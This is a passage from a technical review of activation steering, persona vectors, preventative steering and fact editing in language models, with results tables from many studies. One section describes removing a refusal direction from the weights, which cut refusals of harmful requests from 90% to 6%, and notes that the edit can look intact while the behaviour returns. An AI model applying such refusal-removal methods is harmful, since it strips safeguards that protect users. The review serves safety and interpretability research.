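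Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B, which belongs to the model family used in the original DoLa paper, and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. In most models, the probabilities of true and false answers started rising at the same layer, so comparing layers revealed little about which answer was true.

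Part of DoLa's original success also came from a scoring error. The original paper summed raw scores over the words of an answer, which favoured long answers. Under that scoring, adding a constant to every logit helped Llama 1 7B about as much as DoLa did.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A task vector is the internal state a model reaches after reading five examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. It replaces the state at one layer when the model answers a new question without examples. Function vectors are built from selected attention heads and added to the stream. Shih and colleagues tested both methods on 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared the accuracy with that of the same model given five examples in its prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of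 the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The figures in the middle row are generous because they report the best result across eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, and each test had only 50 word pairs. In a model with 32 layers, that means choosing the best of 2,048 settings. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations reached less than half the accuracy that five examples gave.

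The best settings differed widely between similar models. For naming capitals, GPT-J 6B came close to its best result with a function vector built from two attention heads. Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector worked, and its results kept improving up to 512. Training a model as an assistant helped function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers, the vocabulary size, the type of attention or several other design choices explained the differences, and found no clear pattern.

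The study gives only indirect evidence about the steering vectors in earlier sections, because none of these methods is CAA and the target is recalling a capital rather than flattery. It is much stronger evidence that a method's success on a few models is a poor predictor of its success on another.

### The dispute over size

Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models of 13 billion parameters or more, which suggests that larger models are more dependable. Studies of CAA have mostly reported the opposite.

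Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used CAA on questions about refusal in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The effect became weaker with size, and they summarised it as

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the largest effect at any layer. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, with almost none over the next fivefold increase. The good fit is also weak evidence for an exponential law, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through any three points that fall and level off. If $y$ is a change in probability, as in the paper's other plots, the formula breaks down for smaller models.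 It gives 1.66 at one billion parameters, and no probability can change by more than 1.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" a steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. A simpler possibility is that the vectors were smaller relative to the residual stream in larger models. The researchers scaled each vector to the average length of the activation differences in its own model, but did not adjust for the length of the residual stream.

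In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (May 2026) compared OLMo-2-7B with OLMo-2-32B. They wanted examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, so they used a harmonic mean to score how well the answers showed the behaviour, made sense and varied in vocabulary. They tested four behaviours with four ways of building the steering vector, which gave 16 comparisons between the models. The smaller model scored significantly higher in eight and the larger one in two, while the other six were unclear.

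If the models were equally good, chance would produce about one significant result in 16, so the smaller model probably was better in this experiment. But both models received the same ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0, at every layer, so the total effect depends on how many layers a model has. In a separate test on the 7B model, a strength of 0.7 at every layer produced training data about as useful as a strength of 9 at a single layer. The vectors in the two models' residual streams may also differ in length. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion about size to the OLMo models.

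Similar doubts apply to *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), which steered Gemma 2 models between languages and found larger accuracy gains in the smaller ones, but compared them at one fixed strength. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) also adds vectors at every layer with an unscaled coefficient, in models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Deshpande and colleagues count this paper among the conflicting evidence on size.

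*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Billa steered five sizes of Pythia towards particular words, such as "Europe" or "Asia" in questions about continents.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average measured gain in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

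Billa counted a concept as steerable when a forecast predicted that steering would succeed, so the steady improvement in the first row is in predicted success, not measured success. The second row gives the measured effects. Billa notes that the largest model's average gain is 3.4 times the smallest model's, but the 410-million-parameter model did as well as one 17 times its size, so the increase depends entirely on the poor result at 160 million.

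### One strength, different doses

None of these comparisons controls for relative strength, although the length of the residual stream varies greatly between models. CAA vectors also vary in length, which could compensate for that variation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* checked this as part of an audit of 17 models. In five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, adding an averaged vector at a strength of 1 gave relative strengths between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to model size.

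Suppose, for example, that a small model and a large model respond identically to the same relative strength $\eta$, with an effect of $40\eta - 80\eta^2$. The effect peaks at $\eta = 0.25$ and then declines. A strength of 1 corresponds to $\eta = 0.27$ in the small model and $\eta = 0.12$ in the large one.

| Strength | Relative strength, small model | Effect, small model | Relative strength, large model | Effect, large model |
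|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 3.9 | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 5.0 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −1.7 | 0.24 | 5.0 |

The two models differ only in the scale of the strength setting. An experimenter who uses a strength of 1 would still conclude that the small model is easier to steer, while at a strength of 2 the large model would seem far easier.

The audit therefore specified each push by its relative strength. The researchers built a direction for each of 24 concepts, such as Paris, Einstein or freedom. They measured how much each direction raised the log-probability of words for its concept relative to words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo for Paris. They chose the layer and relative strength using some of the concepts and tested those choices on the rest. A concept passed if its own direction had the intended effect, the paired concept's direction had the opposite effect, and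 random directions had neither.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect in Qwen3 | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Concepts that passed | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling in model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so there was no significant trend. Even at the top of that interval, the effect would rise by only 3.3 across the whole range of sizes, much less than the 10.3 drop between the 1.7B and 4B models.

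The interval is also too narrow for a claim about size in general, because it reflects variation between concepts, not between models. Treating the five models as the sample gives a range of roughly −4 to +4 per doubling, which includes both a large rise and a large fall. The audit describes the test as underpowered and doesn't conclude that size makes no difference.

Before these corrections, the effect appeared to grow steadily with model size. It did so only when the researchers combined unscaled steering strengths, one fixed layer and a score based on the first token of the target word. Correcting any one of these removed the apparent growth. The fixed layer was two-thirds of the way through each network, but all five models responded best to steering about four-fifths of the way through.

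Steering also worked in the five audited models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, with average effects ranging from 4.5 to 22.9. The researchers searched fewer settings for these models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models.

The model family seems to matter at least as much as size. Among models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the effect was 7.0 in Ministral, 11.0 in Llama 3.1, 13.2 in Qwen3 and 21.0 in Gemma 2. The families are not strictly comparable, since the Qwen3 models had no assistant training and the others did. But the effect varied threefold among models of almost the same size, so it is hard to learn much about the influence of size from two or three models.

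Matching the relative strength does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because later layers may amplify a push in one model and dampen it in another, as acknowledged in the audit.

Side effects might also depend on model size. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, and benchmark scores dropped at certain angles. The paper attributes the drop to interference between features and considers smaller models more susceptible to it. That agrees with the earlier calculation that random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. However, the paper doesn't test this explanation by comparing model sizes at matched steering strength.

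### A forecast from the output layer

A direct measurement on the model may be a better guide than its size. Earlier forecasts used the geometry of the training examples or the properties of individual SAE features. Billa's forecast uses the model's output layer, which turns the final residual stream into logits. Applying the output layer to the residual stream from an earlier layer is called the logit lens, which DoLa also uses.

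For a set of $N$ prompts with known answers, Billa measures how often the output layer already ranks the right word first at layer $\ell$:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

$W_U$ is the output layer's matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and $t_i$ is the correct next word for prompt $i$. In Gemma-2-2B, the correct continent ranked first on about 41% of 180 prompts at the best layer. The correct word never ranked first at any layer for prompts answered with "ancient" or "modern".

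Billa then built a vector from the average difference between prompts with a particular answer and the rest, and added it at each layer in turn. The continent vector raised the target word's probability by up to 0.198, but the age vector had no effect. The proposed explanation is that the output layer is roughly linear, so adding a vector raises a word's logit to the extent that the output layer would produce that word from the vector alone. This is most plausible at late layers, where little computation remains between the added vector and the output.

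Across 24 pairs of answers (23 in some models), the rank correlation between the highest accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The correlation is high partly because many concepts had both an accuracy and an effect near zero. The last column leaves out the concepts whose accuracy never exceeded 0.1, with the number remaining in brackets.

| Model | All concepts | Accuracy above 0.1 |
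|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14) |

The forecast is therefore good at identifying concepts that won't respond. It also ranks the more promising concepts well in three models, but is much less useful for this in Pythia and Gemma.

Billa also pushed some concepts much harder than others within a single model, because the vectors kept their natural lengths. In Gemma-2-2B, these lengths ranged from 2.4 for "natural or artificial" to 149 for arithmetic, or roughly 0.003 and 0.19 of the average stream length of 772 reported earlier for that model. A push as small as 0.003 could hardly have shown an effect.

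Billa gives the vector lengths for ten concepts, chosen to cover the full range of results. Among these, vector length has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the steering effect, compared with 0.55 for the accuracy forecast. Ten concepts are too few to tell which predicts better. Repeating the test at equal relative strength would show how much of the forecast's success comes from longer vectors.

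### Three regimes

Low accuracy at the output layer can mean that the model hasn't computed the answer yet, or that it has the answer in a form the output layer can't decode. To distinguish these cases, Billa trained a small neural network to adjust the internal state before the output layer decodes it. The two measurements define three regimes.

| Right answer with the trained network | Right answer from the output layer alone | Forecast |
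|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | No steering method works at this layer |
| Often | Rarely | An averaged vector fails, but another method, such as an SAE feature, might work |
| Often | Often | An averaged vector works |

Layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B was in the middle regime for all five of Billa's broader groups of questions, which included arithmetic and geography. The trained network found more than 70% of the answers and the output layer found none. Averaged vectors had practically no effect in Gemma's middle layers but worked at late layers. In one demonstration, a vector meant to replace London with Paris changed nothing at layer 13. When the vector was applied at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

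Billa describes the middle regime as information that is present but encoded non-linearly. Another of Billa's results makes that doubtful, because simple linear classifiers could tell the prompts with the target answer from the rest at every layer, with more than 93% accuracy. Like the similar result from Braun's classifiers, this doesn't prove that the concept has a linear representation, but it fits equally well with a linear representation that isn't aligned with the output layer. The prediction that SAE features would succeed in this regime is still untested.

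The forecast that no method will work is also too strong, because one small network's failure to find an answer doesn't prove that the answer is absent.

### Why the forecast stops at single words

Every answer in Billa's main tests is a single token, which makes accuracy easy to define, but flattery and corrigibility have no single correct next token. To test refusal in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Billa instead had to measure how well a direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Across eight layers, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. The result is encouraging, but the measure is closer to the separation measures from earlier sections than to the output-layer forecast.

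Billa's rule of choosing the layer with the highest single-word accuracy probably won't carry over to behaviours either. In the four transformer families that Billa tested, the output layer recovered almost no answers from the first 70% to 80% of the network. Raj found that CAA worked best for behaviours between about 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so the rule would exclude the layers that worked best.

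One possible reason for the difference is that a vector added near the end of the network can promote "Paris" almost directly. A behaviour such as refusal affects the choice of many words, so its vector may need more layers after it to have the right effect on each one.

The rule can fail badly even for single words. In Gemma-2-2B, it selected a layer that gave at least 99.7% of the best available effect for four of the five groups of questions, but for geography it selected the last layer, where steering had almost no effect. Excluding the last layer fixed this.

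### What carries over from one model to another

Billa suggests using a small model to screen concepts for a larger one, and the results are good. Accuracy in Qwen-1.5B correlated at 0.88 with steering effects in Qwen-7B and at 0.85 with those in Llama-8B, almost as high as when the larger model's own accuracy was used. Across all model pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. Concepts with no effect in any model probably raise these figures too, but screening is meant to rule out such concepts with little compute.

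Broader evidence also suggests that the same targets tend to be easy in different models. Tan and colleagues found this for Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, and the geometric predictors that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested worked in all six of their models.

Layer and strength settings carry over much less well. Raj's best layers for Qwen2.5 were 63% to 70% of the way through the network, so copying the relative depth from a Llama model would mean steering Qwen2.5 too early. Relative strengths also differ between models. A small model can therefore help shorten a list of targets, but people still have to choose the layer and strength on the model they intend to use. They also have to count reversed inputs on that model, because models that agree on which targets are easy may still go wrong on different questions.

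Moving a steering vector from one model to another requires a translation between their internal spaces. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learned such a translation and used it to move steering vectors between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, the moved vectors made the receiving model answer in a chosen language, but they worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

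## Changes made in training or in the weights

A change to the weights lasts, unlike a vector added at run time. Its effect can also vary between inputs, because the model multiplies its weights by activations that differ from one input to the next. In principle, training could therefore correct the model's behaviour on each input by the amount needed, so that fewer inputs produce the opposite of the intended effect. The evidence on this is indirect, because most studies of lasting changes report only averages.

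### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in work with Anthropic on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". The method resembles CAA, but a person only has to describe the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A language model turns the description into questions and two sets of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers the questions under each set of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations under the two sets.

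The vectors can also be used to monitor fine-tuning. If $\bar h_{\text{before}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{after}}$ are a model's average activations on the same prompts before and after training, its movement along the trait direction $v$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Chen and colleagues reported that the further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's direction, the more strongly the model showed that trait. Measuring this shift requires the fine-tuned model's activations, so it can be used to predict the trait only after training, though before anyone has tested the new behaviour.

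Such a correlation doesn't prove that the movement causes the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides better evidence of a cause, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training data generated by another model. Removing a single direction from the fine-tuned model's activations removed over 80% of the preference, and adding that direction to the original model produced 58% of it. Fine-tuning had therefore stored much of this simple preference along one direction.

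Persona directions also seem to exist well before a model becomes an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in Apertus-8B's training generally still steered the finished assistant, although early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard recipe could not extract a direction for some traits, and that pairs of steerable traits sometimes interfered with each other. It concludes that a slider is a poor metaphor for this kind of control.

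### Steering during training

Persona vectors can also change what a model learns. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning shifts the weights less towards it.

Suppose the training data would move a model 3 units towards hallucination. If the added vector supplies 2 of them, the weights learn only the remaining unit, and the finished model moves by that much. If the vector supplies 4, the weights learn to offset the extra unit, and the finished model hallucinates less than it did before training.

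Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared preventative steering with steering after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events more recent than its training data, using 20 differently worded questions and answers for each. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the facts but also made the model hallucinate more. Chen and Arditi then chose the steering strength that brought hallucination back to its original level.

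| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Steering afterwards | 37% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 87 points. Steering during training kept 73 of those points, and steering afterwards kept 31. Steering afterwards also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while steering during training left them almost unchanged. This may be because subtracting a vector after training suppresses true statements along with invented ones, if both involve saying something unfamiliar. During training, gradient descent can compensate for the vector on the facts in the training data.

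This is some evidence that a trained change distinguishes better between inputs, since it reduced hallucination while preserving more of the correct answers. But it comes from one model and one trait, and the hallucination score is based on only 20 questions. It also doesn't show how many individual answers became more prone to hallucination.

Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering while training on medical data that didn't encourage any bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as one would expect if training had changed the weights to counteract the vector.

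### Effects on refusal

A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering. They measured refusal with several tests, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. As the steering strength changed, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points, but refusal changed a great deal in the hallucination experiments.

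| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The side effect was welcome and larger than the intended effect. The models trained on hallucination data answered far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data (61% against 8% in Llama), so the hallucination data had probably made the models less likely to refuse. Steering may have prevented some of this damage, which would explain part of the side effect. On another safety test, however, the two Qwen models still complied with at least a quarter of the unsafe requests.

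Sycophancy steering had smaller effects on refusal, and their direction varied between safety tests. Tang and colleagues highlight an increase in Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench, from 8.2% to 11.9%. The percentages they report to one decimal place all fit a test of 159 requests, so the increase would be from 13 successful attacks to 19. Each condition was trained only once, and a difference of six could easily be chance.

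Preventative steering suppressed hallucination much less in Tang and colleagues' experiment than in Chen and Arditi's. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at one and used different training data. Tang and colleagues also tested steering after training, but on the original models, which had little of either trait, so we can't tell from their results whether steering during training or after it controls a trait better.

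*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests preventative steering on harder tasks, in which the training data contains both a trait to keep and a trait to avoid, such as answers in French that also recommend dangerous sports. Across nine tasks, some using models with far more than ten billion parameters, preventative steering was among the better existing methods. It also worked in two of the three tasks where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait.

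Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter to show the unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. Adapters gave a better average trade-off between the two traits, but the confidence intervals were too wide to confirm the difference. An adapter acts on many parts of the network and responds to the input, so it is a less precise intervention than a single direction. These results give no evidence that the vector's precision helped, though the researchers tested the vector at only one strength.

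### Writing a direction into the weights

A steering direction can also go straight into the weights without any training. To remove a direction $d$ of length one, researchers change every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - a\,dd^{\top}W.$$

With $a = 1$, the matrices no longer write anything along $d$. A plus sign in place of the minus amplifies the direction instead.

Suppose three inputs have amounts 5, 2 and 0 of a property. Subtracting a fixed vector of length 3 along the property's direction leaves 2, −1 and −3, while removing the direction leaves 0 in all three, so removal treats the inputs more evenly in one sense. Amplifying the property by half gives 7.5, 3 and 0, which makes the inputs less even and can't introduce the property where it is absent. These amounts describe activations, and behaviour may still differ from one input to another.

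Glass, Tucker and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026) tested how well such edits survive further training. They weakened or removed a refusal direction in five models and separately amplified a direction for brief answers. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%, and the length of answers to requests for a short summary fell from 108 tokens to 61. The researchers then trained the edited models on a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows how much of each effect remained.

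| Model | Refusal removal | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 118% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 122% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −4% | −3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 29% |

Figures above 100% mean that answers became even shorter during the later training, which may itself favour short answers. The three smallest models kept the most of the reduction in length, but all three are Llama models, so size may not be the reason.

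About 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals, which was apparently enough to restore much of the behaviour. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, where the pressure to refuse was weaker, the models kept 98% of the refusal effect on average.

Training barely changed the edit, restoring on average only 0.4% of the removed component across all the runs, even in models that had started refusing again. These models had evidently learned another way to refuse. Someone who inspected the weights would find the edit intact and could wrongly conclude that the model still would not refuse. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

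### Editing a single fact

Editing a fact has a more exact target than changing a trait, since the aim is to change one answer without affecting anything else. The best-known method, ROME (Meng et al., 2022), treats an MLP layer as a lookup table. Activations at the subject's name, such as "Prince", form a key $k$. The layer's output matrix $W$ turns this key into a value $Wk$, which later layers use to answer questions about Prince.

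To change a fact, the editor finds a new value $v^*$ that leads to the desired answer and stores it under the same key. The smallest change to the matrix that does this is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

ROME uses a refined version that disturbs common keys less. The simple version is enough to show where side effects should appear. For another key $q$, the layer's output changes by

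$$\frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}\,(v^* - Wk).$$

If $q$ is at right angles to $k$, nothing changes. If $q \cdot k$ is a tenth of $k \cdot k$, a tenth of the edit is added to the other subject's value. But every question about Prince uses almost the same key, so nearly the whole change applies when someone asks about his mother. An edit should therefore be safest for unrelated subjects and riskiest for other facts about the same subject.

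### Which other facts should change

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests both the facts that should follow from an edit and those that should stay the same. One example edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
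| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

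The benchmark has thousands of edits with questions of these kinds. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose answers the model already knew in the form the test required. After ROME edited facts about popular subjects in the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model got 22.0% of the logical consequences right and preserved 20.6% of the facts about the subject that were unrelated to the edit.

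Stating the new fact in a prompt that began "Imagine that" worked much better than editing the weights. With the prompt, the same model got 57.2% of the consequences right and preserved 78.0% of the unrelated facts. The edit in the weights lasts longer, but the prompt lets the model use the new fact in its ordinary reasoning.

ROME's failures were also hard to anticipate. In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5%. In the rest, it avoided the question or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. A new error may be worse than an outdated answer because it is harder to check for.

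Newer models may preserve more unrelated facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the same test on LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 and found that 41% to 65% of the unrelated facts about the edited subject survived, so changing one fact still disrupted many others. These figures cover only successful edits, of which there were as few as 18 in some conditions, so they don't measure progress precisely.

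### Forecasting which facts will change

The formula for $q$ suggests that overlap between activations could predict side effects before anyone makes an edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. They calculated the cosine between a model's activations for two facts at one middle layer, then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed on the other.

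Across three models and five editing methods, including ROME, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with the overall change in the logits and 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the probability of the original answer. An earlier method based on gradients did worse in every comparison.

These are some of the strongest forecasts of side effects for any intervention in small models, and they need only one short calculation per fact. The correlations are somewhat inflated, however, because Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of side effects. Correlations are usually higher across a wide range than in a random sample, where most pairs might barely affect each other. The cosine also predicts only the size of a change, not whether an answer will become wrong or more confident, but it can help an editor decide which facts to recheck.

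### Success in realistic answers

Papers on fact editing often report that about 96% of edits succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers, and only 38.5% of the edits worked when the model answered normally. Two of the methods scored 1.2% and 21.6%, and the other four averaged 52%.

The older tests made the task easier in two ways. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts the next one. A model can then get the first token of a three-token answer wrong, receive the correct one anyway, and still score two out of three. The tests also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model would have added.

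Yang, Sun and colleagues separated these effects using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. The following figures come from tests without teacher forcing, in which a language model judged whether each answer was correct. FT-M is a restricted form of ordinary fine-tuning, and MEMIT extends ROME to many edits at once.

| Method | Answer cut to the correct length | Model decides when to stop | Model decides when to stop, with task instructions |
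|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.4% | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 88.6% | 46.1% | 52.9% |
| FT-M | 100% | 20.2% | 52.8% |

Most of the loss came from what the models wrote after the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In another case, the model answered correctly but added a false statement. A user might still find the right answer in some of these outputs, so the stricter score partly measures text quality rather than whether the fact is there. That is reasonable, since editing is supposed to leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

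With task instructions, ROME did only slightly better than the fine-tuning method. Its more precise intervention gave little advantage in reliability.

A model's owner would probably want to make more than one edit. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% in each of three models. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but it also damaged much of the models' unrelated knowledge. The formula offers a possible explanation. Each edit slightly changes the values stored under other keys, and after 1,000 edits those changes may add up to more than the value stored under any one key. Yang, Sun and colleagues found few side effects on unrelated subjects after a single edit, which fits this explanation because the changes from one edit can be too small to notice.

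### Models built for control

Edits are hard to predict partly because later layers transform them in complicated ways. Another approach is to train a model so that nothing complicated happens after the point of control. Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word several fixed sense vectors. The model represents its context as a weighted sum of these vectors, and the logits are a linear function of that sum:

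$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_\ell \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \text{logit}_w = E_w \cdot o_i.$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $j$, $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight in the current context, and $E_w$ is the output vector for word $w$. Increasing one sense vector by a fraction $s$ changes the logit of $w$ by exactly $s\,\alpha_{\ell ij}\,E_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell$. The change varies between contexts because $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ does, but anyone can calculate it in advance. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million, so this control required about 37% more parameters.

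Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies a related idea to a much larger model. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in several missing words at a time instead of always writing from left to right. Its technical report from June 2026, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a module between the last layer and the output that rebuilds the internal state from three parts:

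$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. The second covers concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so raising the activity $k_i$ of a concept by $\delta$ changes the logit of word $y$ by exactly $\delta\,K_i \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is the output vector for that word.

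If the product $K_i \cdot W_y$ for a tenancy-law concept is 6 for "lease" and −1 for "song", raising the concept's activity by 0.5 adds 3 to the logit for "lease" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit for "song". This multiplies the odds of "lease" relative to "song" by about 33, regardless of the rest of the text. At this last step, the scaling, addition and uniformity premises hold for the logits by design. The probabilities still depend on the context, and so does everything the model writes after the next word.

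The steering that Guide Labs tested is less predictable than this calculation. To strengthen a concept, they add its vector at every layer from a chosen depth onwards, so its effect passes through ordinary non-linear layers before reaching the module. Steering was unreliable in the first fully trained version. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any strength, and Guide Labs traced this to the lack of steering during training. They then trained the model to respond to added concept vectors. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2.

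| Version and method | Concept | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First version, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First version, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the first version, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but prompting scored higher overall because it produced better text, even though the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. The further training brought steering almost level with that score, but it also improved the model's general abilities, so prompting might now score higher too.

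The last column also hides uneven results, because it is the harmonic mean of the average scores. If half the answers scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, although every answer had failed on one measure. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each answer and averaged the results, the improved version's score fell from 1.148 to 0.963.

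An earlier test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) has the same problem. Across 100 concepts and 20 prompts, steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. If the judge gave whole points, at least a fifth of the steered answers showed no sign of the concept. So a design that lets us calculate exactly how steering changes the next logits doesn't ensure reliable steering of whole answers.

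The design also has drawbacks. Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model but about 89% in a 10-million-parameter one, so it is poorly suited to the smallest models. On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the design. Labelled concepts also give only partial control, because about 12% of the total size of the logit contributions bypasses the module's concepts, and part of the rest comes from unnamed concepts.

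## Case reports and experience in use

People have also steered models to build products and to repair particular faults. These cases can test things that benchmarks leave out, such as whether a fix still helps when someone changes the model's settings. But one success shows that a method can work, not how often. People also publish successes more readily than failures, so even a handful of good cases is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

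### A product for steering features

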